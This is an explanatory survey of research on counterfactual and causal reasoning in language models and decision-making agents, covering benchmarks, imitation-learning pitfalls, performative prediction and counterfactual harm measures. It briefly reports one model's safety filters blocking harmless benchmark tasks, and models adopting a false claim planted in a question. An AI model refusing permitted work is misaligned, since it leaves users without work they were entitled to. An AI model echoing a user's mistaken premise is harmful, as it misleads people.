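Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, test each stage separately. They added annotations to 11 existing datasets of text, images, arithmetic and code, so that they could check whether a model can:

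1. identify the action, the outcome, the variables that influence both, and the variables in between
2. draw the causal graph
3. recognize what the counterfactual question changes
4. work out the new outcome.

Some kinds of material already caused problems at the first stage, identifying the variables. The scores combine how many of the variables a model found with how many of its answers were correct, and 100 is perfect. In short everyday stories, GPT-5 scored 92.3 for identifying the action and 87.4 for the variables between the action and its result. It scored 69.3 and 63.2 on questions about running computer code, and 74.7 and 69.6 on images where the task was to count objects in a changed scene. The variables in between were usually the hardest to find, perhaps because a text often mentions an action and its result without explaining the mechanism. A model that overlooks such a variable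 may hold it fixed when it should change.

This design leaves out abduction. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a student from a low-income family studied 5 hours a week without a tutor and scored 78. With tutoring, the student would have studied 9 hours and scored 85. The calculation uses the family's income and the tutoring but not the original score of 78, so it would also give 85 for a student from a similar family who had scored 60. Unless income and tutoring completely determine the score, 85 is an interventional prediction for students of this kind, not a counterfactual for this student.

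### Working with data, and declining to answer

In the benchmarks above, the question contains all the numbers. But a working analyst has a description of a situation and a file of imperfect data, and must first decide whether the data can answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this whole process. Its program draws a random causal model, generates data from it, and has a language model write a matching story about a field such as farming or medicine. An agent then gets the story and the data files, and can write and run code. Some variables appear only through noisy measurements.

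In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The unmeasured permeability of the subsoil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil erodes. The subsidy is an instrument, so the average effect of irrigation on erosion could be identified with an added assumption about the form of the equations. Neither the story nor the graph provides that assumption, so the effect is not identifiable and the correct response is to decline to give a number.

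Twelve agents each took two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks whose mix resembles real datasets, and the hard exam has 200 tasks, mostly with very noisy data. The table shows the average share of yes/no and abstention tasks that some of the agents passed. It also shows their overall scores, which include numerical estimates and are better when lower.

| Agent | Passed, realistic | Passed, hard | Overall, realistic | Overall, hard |
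|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 0.66 | 1.59 |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.1% is impressive, but each run had only 34 tasks, 32 of which it passed in all three runs. Claude Fable 5.1 would probably have done better on the realistic exam if its safety filters had not blocked some harmless tasks. Leban and colleagues left stories that triggered these filters out of the hard exam.

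Every agent could read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The most common reasoning error came in the next step, when agents claimed that an effect was identifiable although the graph did not support this. They usually made this claim because the story contained an instrument. Even agents that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. A user who sees only confident, mostly correct answers to ordinary questions would not know that the agent also answers many unanswerable ones.

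The agents also overstated their precision. On both exams, their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was in the right place but too narrow. For example, an agent might make a good estimate of 5.2 for an effect whose true value is 5.0, but give an interval of 5.1 to 5.3. This is why GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall on the hard exam despite making the best yes/no and abstention decisions.

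Leban and colleagues tested the reliability of three agents by running each one ten times on 45 tasks. GPT-6 Astra mostly passed or failed the same yes/no tasks each time. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often passed a task in one run and failed it in another, so one good answer from them is weaker evidence that the next will be good. All three occasionally produced numerical estimates far worse than their best.

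The counterfactual quantities that Leban and colleagues describe are averages over groups, such as the average effect on those who were treated. Good estimates of them are therefore no evidence that an agent could tell what would have happened to one farmer's field.

### Policy findings that defy intuition

The causal parrots view predicts that models will do best on well-known facts. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested how well models handle such facts when they are surprising, using 40 findings from published economics and social science. One famous study found that parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare center began fining them for lateness. Another found that violent crime fell when violent films opened, apparently because potential offenders were at the cinema.

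Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts. For 14 of the findings they only had to reply yes or no, and they were right 98.7% of the time. For the other 26 they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. The table shows their accuracy on these 26, with He's "obvious" and "ambiguous" findings combined in the last column.

| Prompt | 8 counterintuitive findings | 18 other findings |
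|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| List mechanisms and confounders first | 85% | 98% |
| False claim that analysts found no effect | 42% | 31% |

When models were asked directly, the counterintuitive findings were barely harder than the others. Step-by-step reasoning helped with both, but much less with the counterintuitive ones. He suggests that the first step tends to follow intuition and later steps only partly correct it.

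The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only eight findings. The models did very badly on two of them, the daycare fines (39%) and a study in which laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increased violent crime (38%). On the other six, they were right about 79% of the time across all prompts, compared with 68% on the obvious findings. Researchers still dispute the handgun result, so the models' answers there may not be wrong. Three people independently sorted the findings by how intuitive they were, and they agreed only moderately.

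Differences between models were larger. On the eight counterintuitive findings, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 43.2%, where guessing would give 33%. The false claim about analysts is also more worrying than the effect of intuition. It cut accuracy across all 26 findings from 72% to 34%, so a model may repeat a mistaken belief from the user's question as its answer.

He found no relation between how often a study had been cited and how well the models did on it, and takes this as evidence against the view that models only parrot their training text. But all 40 studies were prominent enough that the models had probably read about them, so he was comparing well-known studies with even better-known ones. Invented policies would make a better test, but nobody could know the right answers.

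### Open-ended questions

Many counterfactual questions, such as what the world would be like if smartphones had never caught on, have no single correct answer. One person might describe slower growth of the mobile internet and another different portable devices, and both could be right. WhatIfBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 220 such questions, mostly collected from online forums about science, history and fictional worlds.

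GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The lowest of the six leading models scored 51.99. The total is the average of two parts, both judged by another language model, GPT-5.4:

- For the first part, the judge breaks an answer into separate claims and lists the causal links between them. The score is the share of these links that the answer states explicitly and in a clear direction.
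- For the second part, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

The first part does not measure whether the links are true. If an answer states that people without smartphones would read more maps, and that more map reading would cause sea levels to fall, both links should count in its favor because they are explicit and clear. The second part can penalize such false links, but it relies on GPT-5.4's own knowledge of history and science. Human ratings of the answers correlated well with the judge's (0.83, compared with 0.94 between two people), and replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 left the ranking unchanged. These results are good evidence that the scores reflect what readers think of an explanation, but they provide no evidence that events would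 have unfolded as described, which nobody can check.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the judge is told to reject a link when in doubt and to choose the lower of two possible ratings, while the models are told only to answer "carefully and directly". A historian who answered the same way might also score well below 100. The ranking of the six models closely follows a general index of model ability (correlation 0.94), so the test may mostly measure how well a model writes a thorough explanation.

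It is more useful for finding typical faults. Among the answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a gap in the causal chain, where the answer skips the steps between the premise and a distant consequence. GPT-5.5 skipped steps in 49% of its weak answers but strayed from the premise in only 15%, while the other models strayed in 30% to 39%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.6 points higher when told to work through the causal structure before answering. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on both CausalDS exams, so these scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

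### Training models to reason counterfactually

The simplest remedy is to train models on counterfactual questions with known answers. Clarke and colleagues did this with four small open models, which scored between 52% and 64% on CLadder before training. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which suggests that they were not learning a difficult skill.

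Testing the trained models on CounterBench gives a better idea of what they learned. All four scored about 50% on it before training and between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder examples. They may have learned patterns of phrasing that the two benchmarks share, because the random forest did better than any of the four. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Junqi Chen, Sirui Chen and Chaochao Lu, 2026) also reports large gains from further training on data from synthetic causal models but, as Clarke and colleagues point out, does not examine whether the models learned to reason or learned shortcuts.

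Counterfactual questions about computer programs are harder to answer from wording alone. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), by Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues, turns each question into code with a hidden input. Suppose a program takes a visible number x and a hidden number r, and returns x + r if x is above 3 and x × r otherwise. It returned 10 when x was 4, and the question is what it would have returned if x had been 2. The model has to infer that r was 6, change x, and follow the other branch to get 12. Researchers can check the answer by running the program, so they can produce any number of questions without writing an answer key.

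Counterfactual questions require abduction, which means inferring hidden values from what happened, but many benchmarks leave it out. Vashishtha and colleagues tested models on questions about code and found that the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 25% to 40% when they had to infer a hidden value as well as predict the effect of a change. Training smaller models to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning helped with similar programs but made them worse at counterfactual math problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, raised accuracy on new kinds of programs to between 1.5 and 2 times the original level and also helped with the math problems. Improvement on a different kind of problem is better evidence of a general skill than a high score on questions generated in the same way as the training questions.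 However, the code in these questions states exactly how everything works, unlike descriptions of patients or policies.

Double counterfactual consistency is a technique that needs no answer key. The model first solves a problem, then works out how the answer would differ if one premise changed. Next, it treats the changed version as real and works out what the answer would be if the premise changed back. This should match the original answer. For example, a shop that sells 6 boxes of 4 pens sells 24 pens. With 5 pens in each box it would have sold 30, and going back to 4 should give 24 again. Researchers can use the check to measure a model's consistency or to discard answers that fail it. But a model that ignored both changes and answered 24 every time would also pass.

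## Choosing an action from predictions

A language model can do well on a test of causal reasoning and still choose bad actions if it bases its choices on the wrong calculation. Suppose a company's repair assistant has to decide whether to patch or rebuild a faulty program. Its log covers 200 faults, half easy and half hard. Technicians patched most of the easy cases and rebuilt most of the hard ones.

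| Fault | Patched | Patch worked | Rebuilt | Rebuild worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

Rebuilding works more often than patching on both easy and hard faults, even though patching looks better in the bottom row. The assistant would succeed in 70% of cases if it always rebuilt and in 55% if it always patched.

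The bottom row gives E[value | action], where E stands for the average. To maximize expected value, an agent instead needs E[value | do(action)], given what it knows about the case. An assistant that can tell easy faults from hard ones can estimate this from the log, as long as nothing else influenced both the technicians' choices and the results.

Experience does not always correct the mistake. Once the assistant patches everything, its success rate falls to 55%. This is below the 58% recorded for rebuilding, so an assistant that keeps updating its figures would switch to rebuilding. If the log had shown 50% for rebuilding, the assistant would have kept patching indefinitely.

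A robot that plans with rollouts uses its world model to estimate what would happen if it took a given action (the interventional quantity), provided the model has learned what actions cause. Several common training methods skip this calculation and instead train a system to predict which action someone would have taken.

### Copying the wrong cause

In imitation learning, a policy learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recorded driving well, because the light stays on while the driver keeps braking. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a pedestrian in front of the car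 may not make it brake at all. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can do this kind of damage by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five simple control tasks and video games. The policies then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played.

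Dequan Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies, only one of which received the car's past positions as input. That policy predicted the recorded driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy on held-out recordings would have picked the worse driver, because the misleading correlation between past positions and the driver's actions is present in those recordings too.

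The remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to:

1. Train one network to imitate the expert from many random subsets of the inputs.
2. Let it act using different subsets, and record the total reward for each. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.
3. Estimate how much each input helps, and keep the ones that do.

On two control tasks, the method by de Haan and colleagues found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded an on-screen number that showed the previous action. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate features of the scene, and they did not test it on realistic driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the common case in which a policy repeats its previous action. Its method can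 learn from recordings alone because the designers know in advance which variable is misleading.

Robots still make this kind of mistake. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot policies learned to pack a fast-food order from recordings in which an operator packed one burger and then the fries. Every recording started with two burgers on the table, so the fries always came next when one burger was left. When a test started with only one burger, the policies skipped it and reached for the fries, as if they had already packed a burger. Recordings with different numbers of burgers would have broken this link.

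Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a related problem when a person corrects a robot on site. They leave the robot's large pretrained policy unchanged and train a small network to add a correction to its actions. The training target is the person's action minus the pretrained policy's action. If the small network receives the pretrained policy's action as an input, it can learn to cancel that action. It would then have to learn the whole task from a few corrections.

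On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the pretrained policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the small network raised this to 95%, but when the network also received the pretrained policy's action as input, success fell to 40%. These figures come from few trials. The mechanism also differs from the one in the brake light case, since the misleading input is part of the training target.

Guo and colleagues note that some researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In covariate shift, a policy's small errors lead it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches helps under either explanation, but it can take a great deal of the expert's time.

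### Treating its own output as evidence

A model that predicts an expert's actions can make another mistake when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there.

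Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize:

P(prize | opens box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when the model treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is. The prize's location influenced the expert's choice but not the model's, so the model can learn about the location from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

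One test used five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with no preference, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own play as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

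In three runs of 20 rounds, models that made this mistake settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. In three runs where models treated past actions as interventions, they explored more and mostly played the best machine by the end. These six runs only illustrate the effect, but the calculation shows why a model that makes this mistake can keep playing a losing machine.

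Ortega and colleagues proposed a training remedy called "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts what the expert would do and then acts on its own prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done at that point, and training makes the model better at predicting this. The model thus learns what to do after its own actions, including its mistakes. This requires an expert who can respond during training, because recordings stop being relevant once the model does something the expert did not do. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

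The same mistake can affect language models, which generate text by predicting what a person would write next. If a model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may then treat its own sentence as a statement from someone who had read the menu. The effect is small when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts, and it disappears when there are no hidden facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it treats the agent's actions as choices from outside the model of the environment. Current language models are trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this argument alone how often they make the mistake.

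### Mistaking luck for skill

Another way to choose an action is to predict what people did when things went well. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recordings to predict an action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, the user specifies a high reward and takes the action the model predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when results depend partly on chance. Their example has three options:

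- a safe option that always pays 1 point
- a small bet that pays 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average
- a big bet that loses 5 points on average.

Each option is equally common in the recordings. People chose the safe option in two thirds of the episodes that ended with exactly 1 point, and the small bet in the other third. A policy that copies these episodes to get 1 point therefore loses 0.17 points on average, although the safe option gives 1 point every time. Setting the target to the big bet's winnings is worse, because the policy then copies only people who won that bet. More data does not help, because it only makes the estimates of these shares more precise.

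In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer won 57% of games at best, and training on 20 times as much data made no difference. A standard method that estimates the value of each action won 70%.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, won 81%. It sorts the recorded episodes into groups that reflect how the agent behaved but not how lucky it was, then replaces each episode's reward with the average for its group. In the betting example, everyone who took the small bet gets −2.5, including the winners, so a policy given a target of 1 point learns to take the safe option. The sorting depends on a second network trained to predict what the environment will do next, so it may fail if the environment is hard to model.

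Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, is more favorable to copying successes. It proves that the new policy's probability of each action is

old probability × (success rate after that action / average success rate)

If success means getting exactly 1 point, the safe option succeeds 100% of the time, the small bet 50% and the big bet 0%, for an average of 50%. The probability of choosing the safe option doubles to two thirds, and that of the small bet stays at one third. These choices still score much better than the recorded ones, which lost 2.2 points on average. Luck slows the learning, but actions that succeed more often than average still become more likely.

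Russo proves that one exact update of this kind never lowers the success rate, but the update may barely raise it. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the overall rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

The guarantee covers only the chosen definition of success. If developers count only very high rewards as success, the update can favor options that do badly on average but occasionally do extremely well. For rewards between 0 and 1, developers can avoid this problem by labeling each episode a success with a probability equal to its reward.

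Developers of language models often generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. The model's own choices fully determine the text, so no outside luck affects it. But a faulty argument sometimes reaches the right answer by chance and passes the filter, so a correct final answer is an imperfect measure of success if developers want sound reasoning.

### When an agent's inclination carries information

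All three methods go wrong because they treat a prediction from observation as a prediction about an intervention. Even correct predictions of each action's average effect can lead to a poor choice when the agent overlooks evidence about its own case.

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on both whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino has set the payouts to exploit these tendencies. The four situations in the table are equally common, and an asterisk marks the machine that gamblers naturally choose.

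| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that each machine pays out 30% of the time. The inspector's experiment is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer either machine.

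A gambler who feels drawn to machine 1 is in the first or the last situation, where machine 2 pays 50% or 40%. Switching therefore wins 45% of the time, and the same is true for someone drawn to machine 2. The right choice is the action a that maximizes

E[Y_a | inclination = i]

where Y_a is the payoff from action a and i is what the agent was about to do. The gambler does not need to know about the drink or the lights.

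The 45% can also be calculated from the inspector's experiment and a record of what gamblers choose, with the same kind of subtraction used to work out how treated patients would have done without a drug. Machine 2 pays 30% on average but only 15% to the half of gamblers drawn to it, so it must pay 45% to the other half.

An agent can also learn this by trial. Before each play, it notes what it is inclined to do, and it keeps a separate estimate for every pair of inclination and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes causal Thompson sampling, a learning method that does this. Standard Thompson sampling ignores inclinations, so in this casino it wins 30 times in 100 plays instead of 45, however long it plays.

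An agent that knows the payoffs never has to do worse by taking its inclination into account. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* proves that the best action that can depend on the inclination does at least as well as the best ordinary intervention, partly because the agent can always ignore its inclination. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives conditions on the causal graph under which the two do equally well.

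The gambler can do without a true counterfactual, although the formula looks like one because it describes what machine 2 would pay someone who was about to play machine 1. The inclination comes before the final choice and is not changed by it, so we can list it as a separate variable that the gambler observes. The formula then becomes an interventional prediction for people with that inclination. An experiment can test this prediction, but it can't show whether a drug killed a particular patient.

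An initial inclination toward an action is useful to an AI system only if it reflects information that the rest of the system lacks. A program that already makes full use of its recorded inputs gains nothing by also consulting its own first guess. The inclination of a person the program advises is more promising. A doctor may lean toward a treatment because of how a patient looks, which was not recorded. However, *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical, so the data needed to choose this way may not exist. It instead uses records of whether patients followed their assigned treatment, which give partial information about the same hidden factors. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat the conflict between the best result and a person's autonomy as a trade-off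 to plan for.

Choosing between actions requires true counterfactuals when the goal itself refers to them, as with an objective that penalizes harm to individuals.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A published prediction can change the outcome it predicts, and researchers now call such predictions performative. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that made it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers avoid a road they expect to be slow.

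Suppose a drive takes 60 − f/2 minutes when an app forecasts f minutes. A forecast of 60 minutes keeps many drivers away, so the drive takes 30. A forecast of 40 minutes comes true, because 60 − 40/2 = 40. In 1954, Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this idea to answer Morgenstern, showing that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and both stay within fixed limits.

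Retraining on the latest results may not produce a forecast that stays accurate once people respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this cycle of prediction and response. In the example, retraining works. A forecast of 30 minutes leads to a 45-minute drive, and using each result as the next forecast gives drives of 37.5 minutes, then about 41, and so on toward 40. But if drivers react more strongly, so that a forecast of f minutes leads to a drive of 120 − 2f minutes, the errors grow. A forecast of 41 then leads to a drive of 38 minutes, followed by 44 and 32.

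*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that there is always an efficient way to find predictions that meet strict standards of accuracy, even when the predictions affect the outcomes. It also warns that such predictions are not always desirable. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas the bank may survive if the forecaster announces that it is safe. Either forecast would then be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

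*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention. On that view, publishing a forecast is an action, and the forecaster should compare what each possible forecast would cause.

### An agent that can foresee its own choice

An agent that models the whole world, itself included, may be able to predict what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. To evaluate the other option, it might calculate

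P($10 | takes the ten) = P($10 and takes the ten) / P(takes the ten)

but the denominator is zero, so the result is undefined.

The problem remains when an agent reasons by logical proof. Suppose the agent looks for proofs of what it gets from each option and takes the option with the higher payoff. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

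1. If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five.
2. Both halves of S would then be true, the second because the agent did not take the ten.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. S is therefore provable.

If the agent finds this proof first, it takes the five. Its reasoning contains no false step, so thinking for longer would not reveal an error.

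One reply is to keep the agent slightly uncertain about its own action, for example by having it occasionally choose at random. Every option then has a probability above zero, so the division works. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) objects that the answer can still be wrong. Suppose an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. It is damaged in every case where it takes that action, so it judges the action to be worse than it is. The repair assistant made the same mistake, and here the confounder is the damage. Deliberate random choices avoid this correlation, but only if they, rather than malfunctions, account for nearly all the cases where the agent takes the unusual action.

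Another reply is to have the agent defy any proof about its own behavior, so that if it proves it will take the five, it takes the ten. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a way to avoid spurious proofs. This rule blocks the argument above because a proof of S would no longer guarantee that the agent takes the five. It prevents the agent from proving in advance what it will do, but leaves the meaning of "if I took the ten" unexplained.

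The third reply is to treat the action as an intervention, as engineers usually do when they leave the agent out of its model of the environment. Setting the action to "take the ten" then yields $10, whatever the agent expects itself to do. This works as long as the agent is clearly separate from its environment. But suppose a second machine runs an exact copy of the agent's program and faces the same choice. If only the first machine takes the ten, one program gives two different outputs for the same input. If both take it, we have also changed the second machine's action, which the first machine's action does not cause. Decision theorists disagree about which of these cases an agent should imagine.

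## Measuring harm and side effects against what would have happened

Suppose half the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. An agent that maximizes recoveries has no reason to prefer either drug, but doctors favor A because B kills some patients who would have lived.

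Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use this example to argue that agents need a measure of harm. They start from a common philosophical definition, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. In their version, the comparison is with a chosen baseline action, such as giving no treatment. The harm done by action a is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

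Here x is the context, y is what happened, ā is the baseline action, y* is an outcome the baseline might have produced, and U measures how good a result is for the person affected. The probability is counterfactual, so calculating it requires abduction from what happened to this person. The max keeps benefits to some people from canceling harm to others. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

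If a recovery counts as 1 and a death as 0, the expected harm of a drug is the share of patients who die on it but would have recovered without treatment.

| Drug | Saved by the drug (benefit) | Killed, but would have lived (harm) | Gain in recoveries over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| B | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The 10% figure is based on the assumption that the fatal reaction to drug B is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's benefit minus its harm always equals its average utility minus that of the baseline. An agent that maximizes average utility will therefore accept any increase in harm if benefit increases by slightly more.

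A harm-averse agent maximizes U − λh instead, where λ is the extra weight on harm. Drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers A for any λ above zero. With λ = 1, it would switch to B only if B's recovery rate rose by more than 10 percentage points with no increase in harm.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has made an investment that will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment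 alone. It makes the trade if λ is above about 12. With a lower λ, it multiplies the investment by 20 because the average gain is so large.

### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

An ordinary objective can produce the same behavior by scoring a death on drug B as worse than a death on drug A, but only while B is the drug that kills. If the agent moves to a population where the drugs have swapped roles, A cures 80% and kills 20%, while B cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome has the same average for each drug as before. The agent therefore still chooses A, which is now the harmful drug.

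Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if another action does at least as well on average and causes less harm. For any ordinary objective, some change in how outcomes come about can make maximizing that objective lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained after the change. The theorem assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that the agent has at least two options besides the baseline, and that the options overlap, meaning that the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. By contrast, maximizing U − λh never leads to a strictly harmful action if λ is above zero.

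However, the agent can maximize U − λh only if it knows the structural causal model. Trials would give identical results before and after the drugs swapped roles, so the agent would also need to know how the drugs work. The theorem also shows only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. It is still a good reason to use a counterfactual objective when designers understand the mechanism.

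*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* gives the condition under which experiments are enough to calculate the average of a score that depends on counterfactuals. The score must be a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. The harm penalty doesn't meet this condition because it applies to two outcomes in combination, dying with the drug and living without it.

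When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm with the largest value the data allow. For both drugs this is 20%, the smaller of the share who recover untreated (50%) and the share who die on the drug (20%). An agent that uses this bound never causes more harm than its λ permits. But it cannot distinguish drug A from drug B, and if λ is above 1.5 it refuses to give either, because it then values treatment (0.8 − 0.2λ) below no treatment (0.5). Outsiders would also find it hard to check the agent's own estimate of harm, since Bellot and colleagues found that an agent's behavior is often consistent with a wide range of beliefs.

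### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues applied their objective to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They used a published model, fitted to randomized trial data, that predicts how much symptoms improve at each dose. The baseline was a dose of zero.

The dose with the largest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a little more improvement comes with a lot more harm, so lower doses could halve the expected harm while reducing the improvement by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by 2%.

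These percentages make the effect look larger than it is. With their formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. That is why λ had to be so large to change the dose at all. The score also covers only symptoms, so a patient whose symptoms improved but who suffered severe side effects would not count as harmed. The calculation also assumes that the other factors affecting a patient's outcome would have been the same at any dose, which the trials could not test.

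### Second thieves and missing gifts

Philosophers have collected cases where simple comparisons seem to give the wrong answer. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the formula gives a harm of zero, but most people would still say Alice harmed him.

To deal with this, Richens and colleagues add a version of the formula that counts only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. If we ignore the path through Eve, she behaves as she actually did and steals nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

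The causal model does not determine which paths to count when measuring harm. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which deters Eve from stealing $2 from him. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same causal structure, but many people think that Alice harmed Bob in the first and not in the second. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring the path through Eve for the theft and including it for the shooting. They argue that direct harm and total harm are different quantities and that people switch between them. This is plausible, but a designer then has to choose one before an agent can use the formula.

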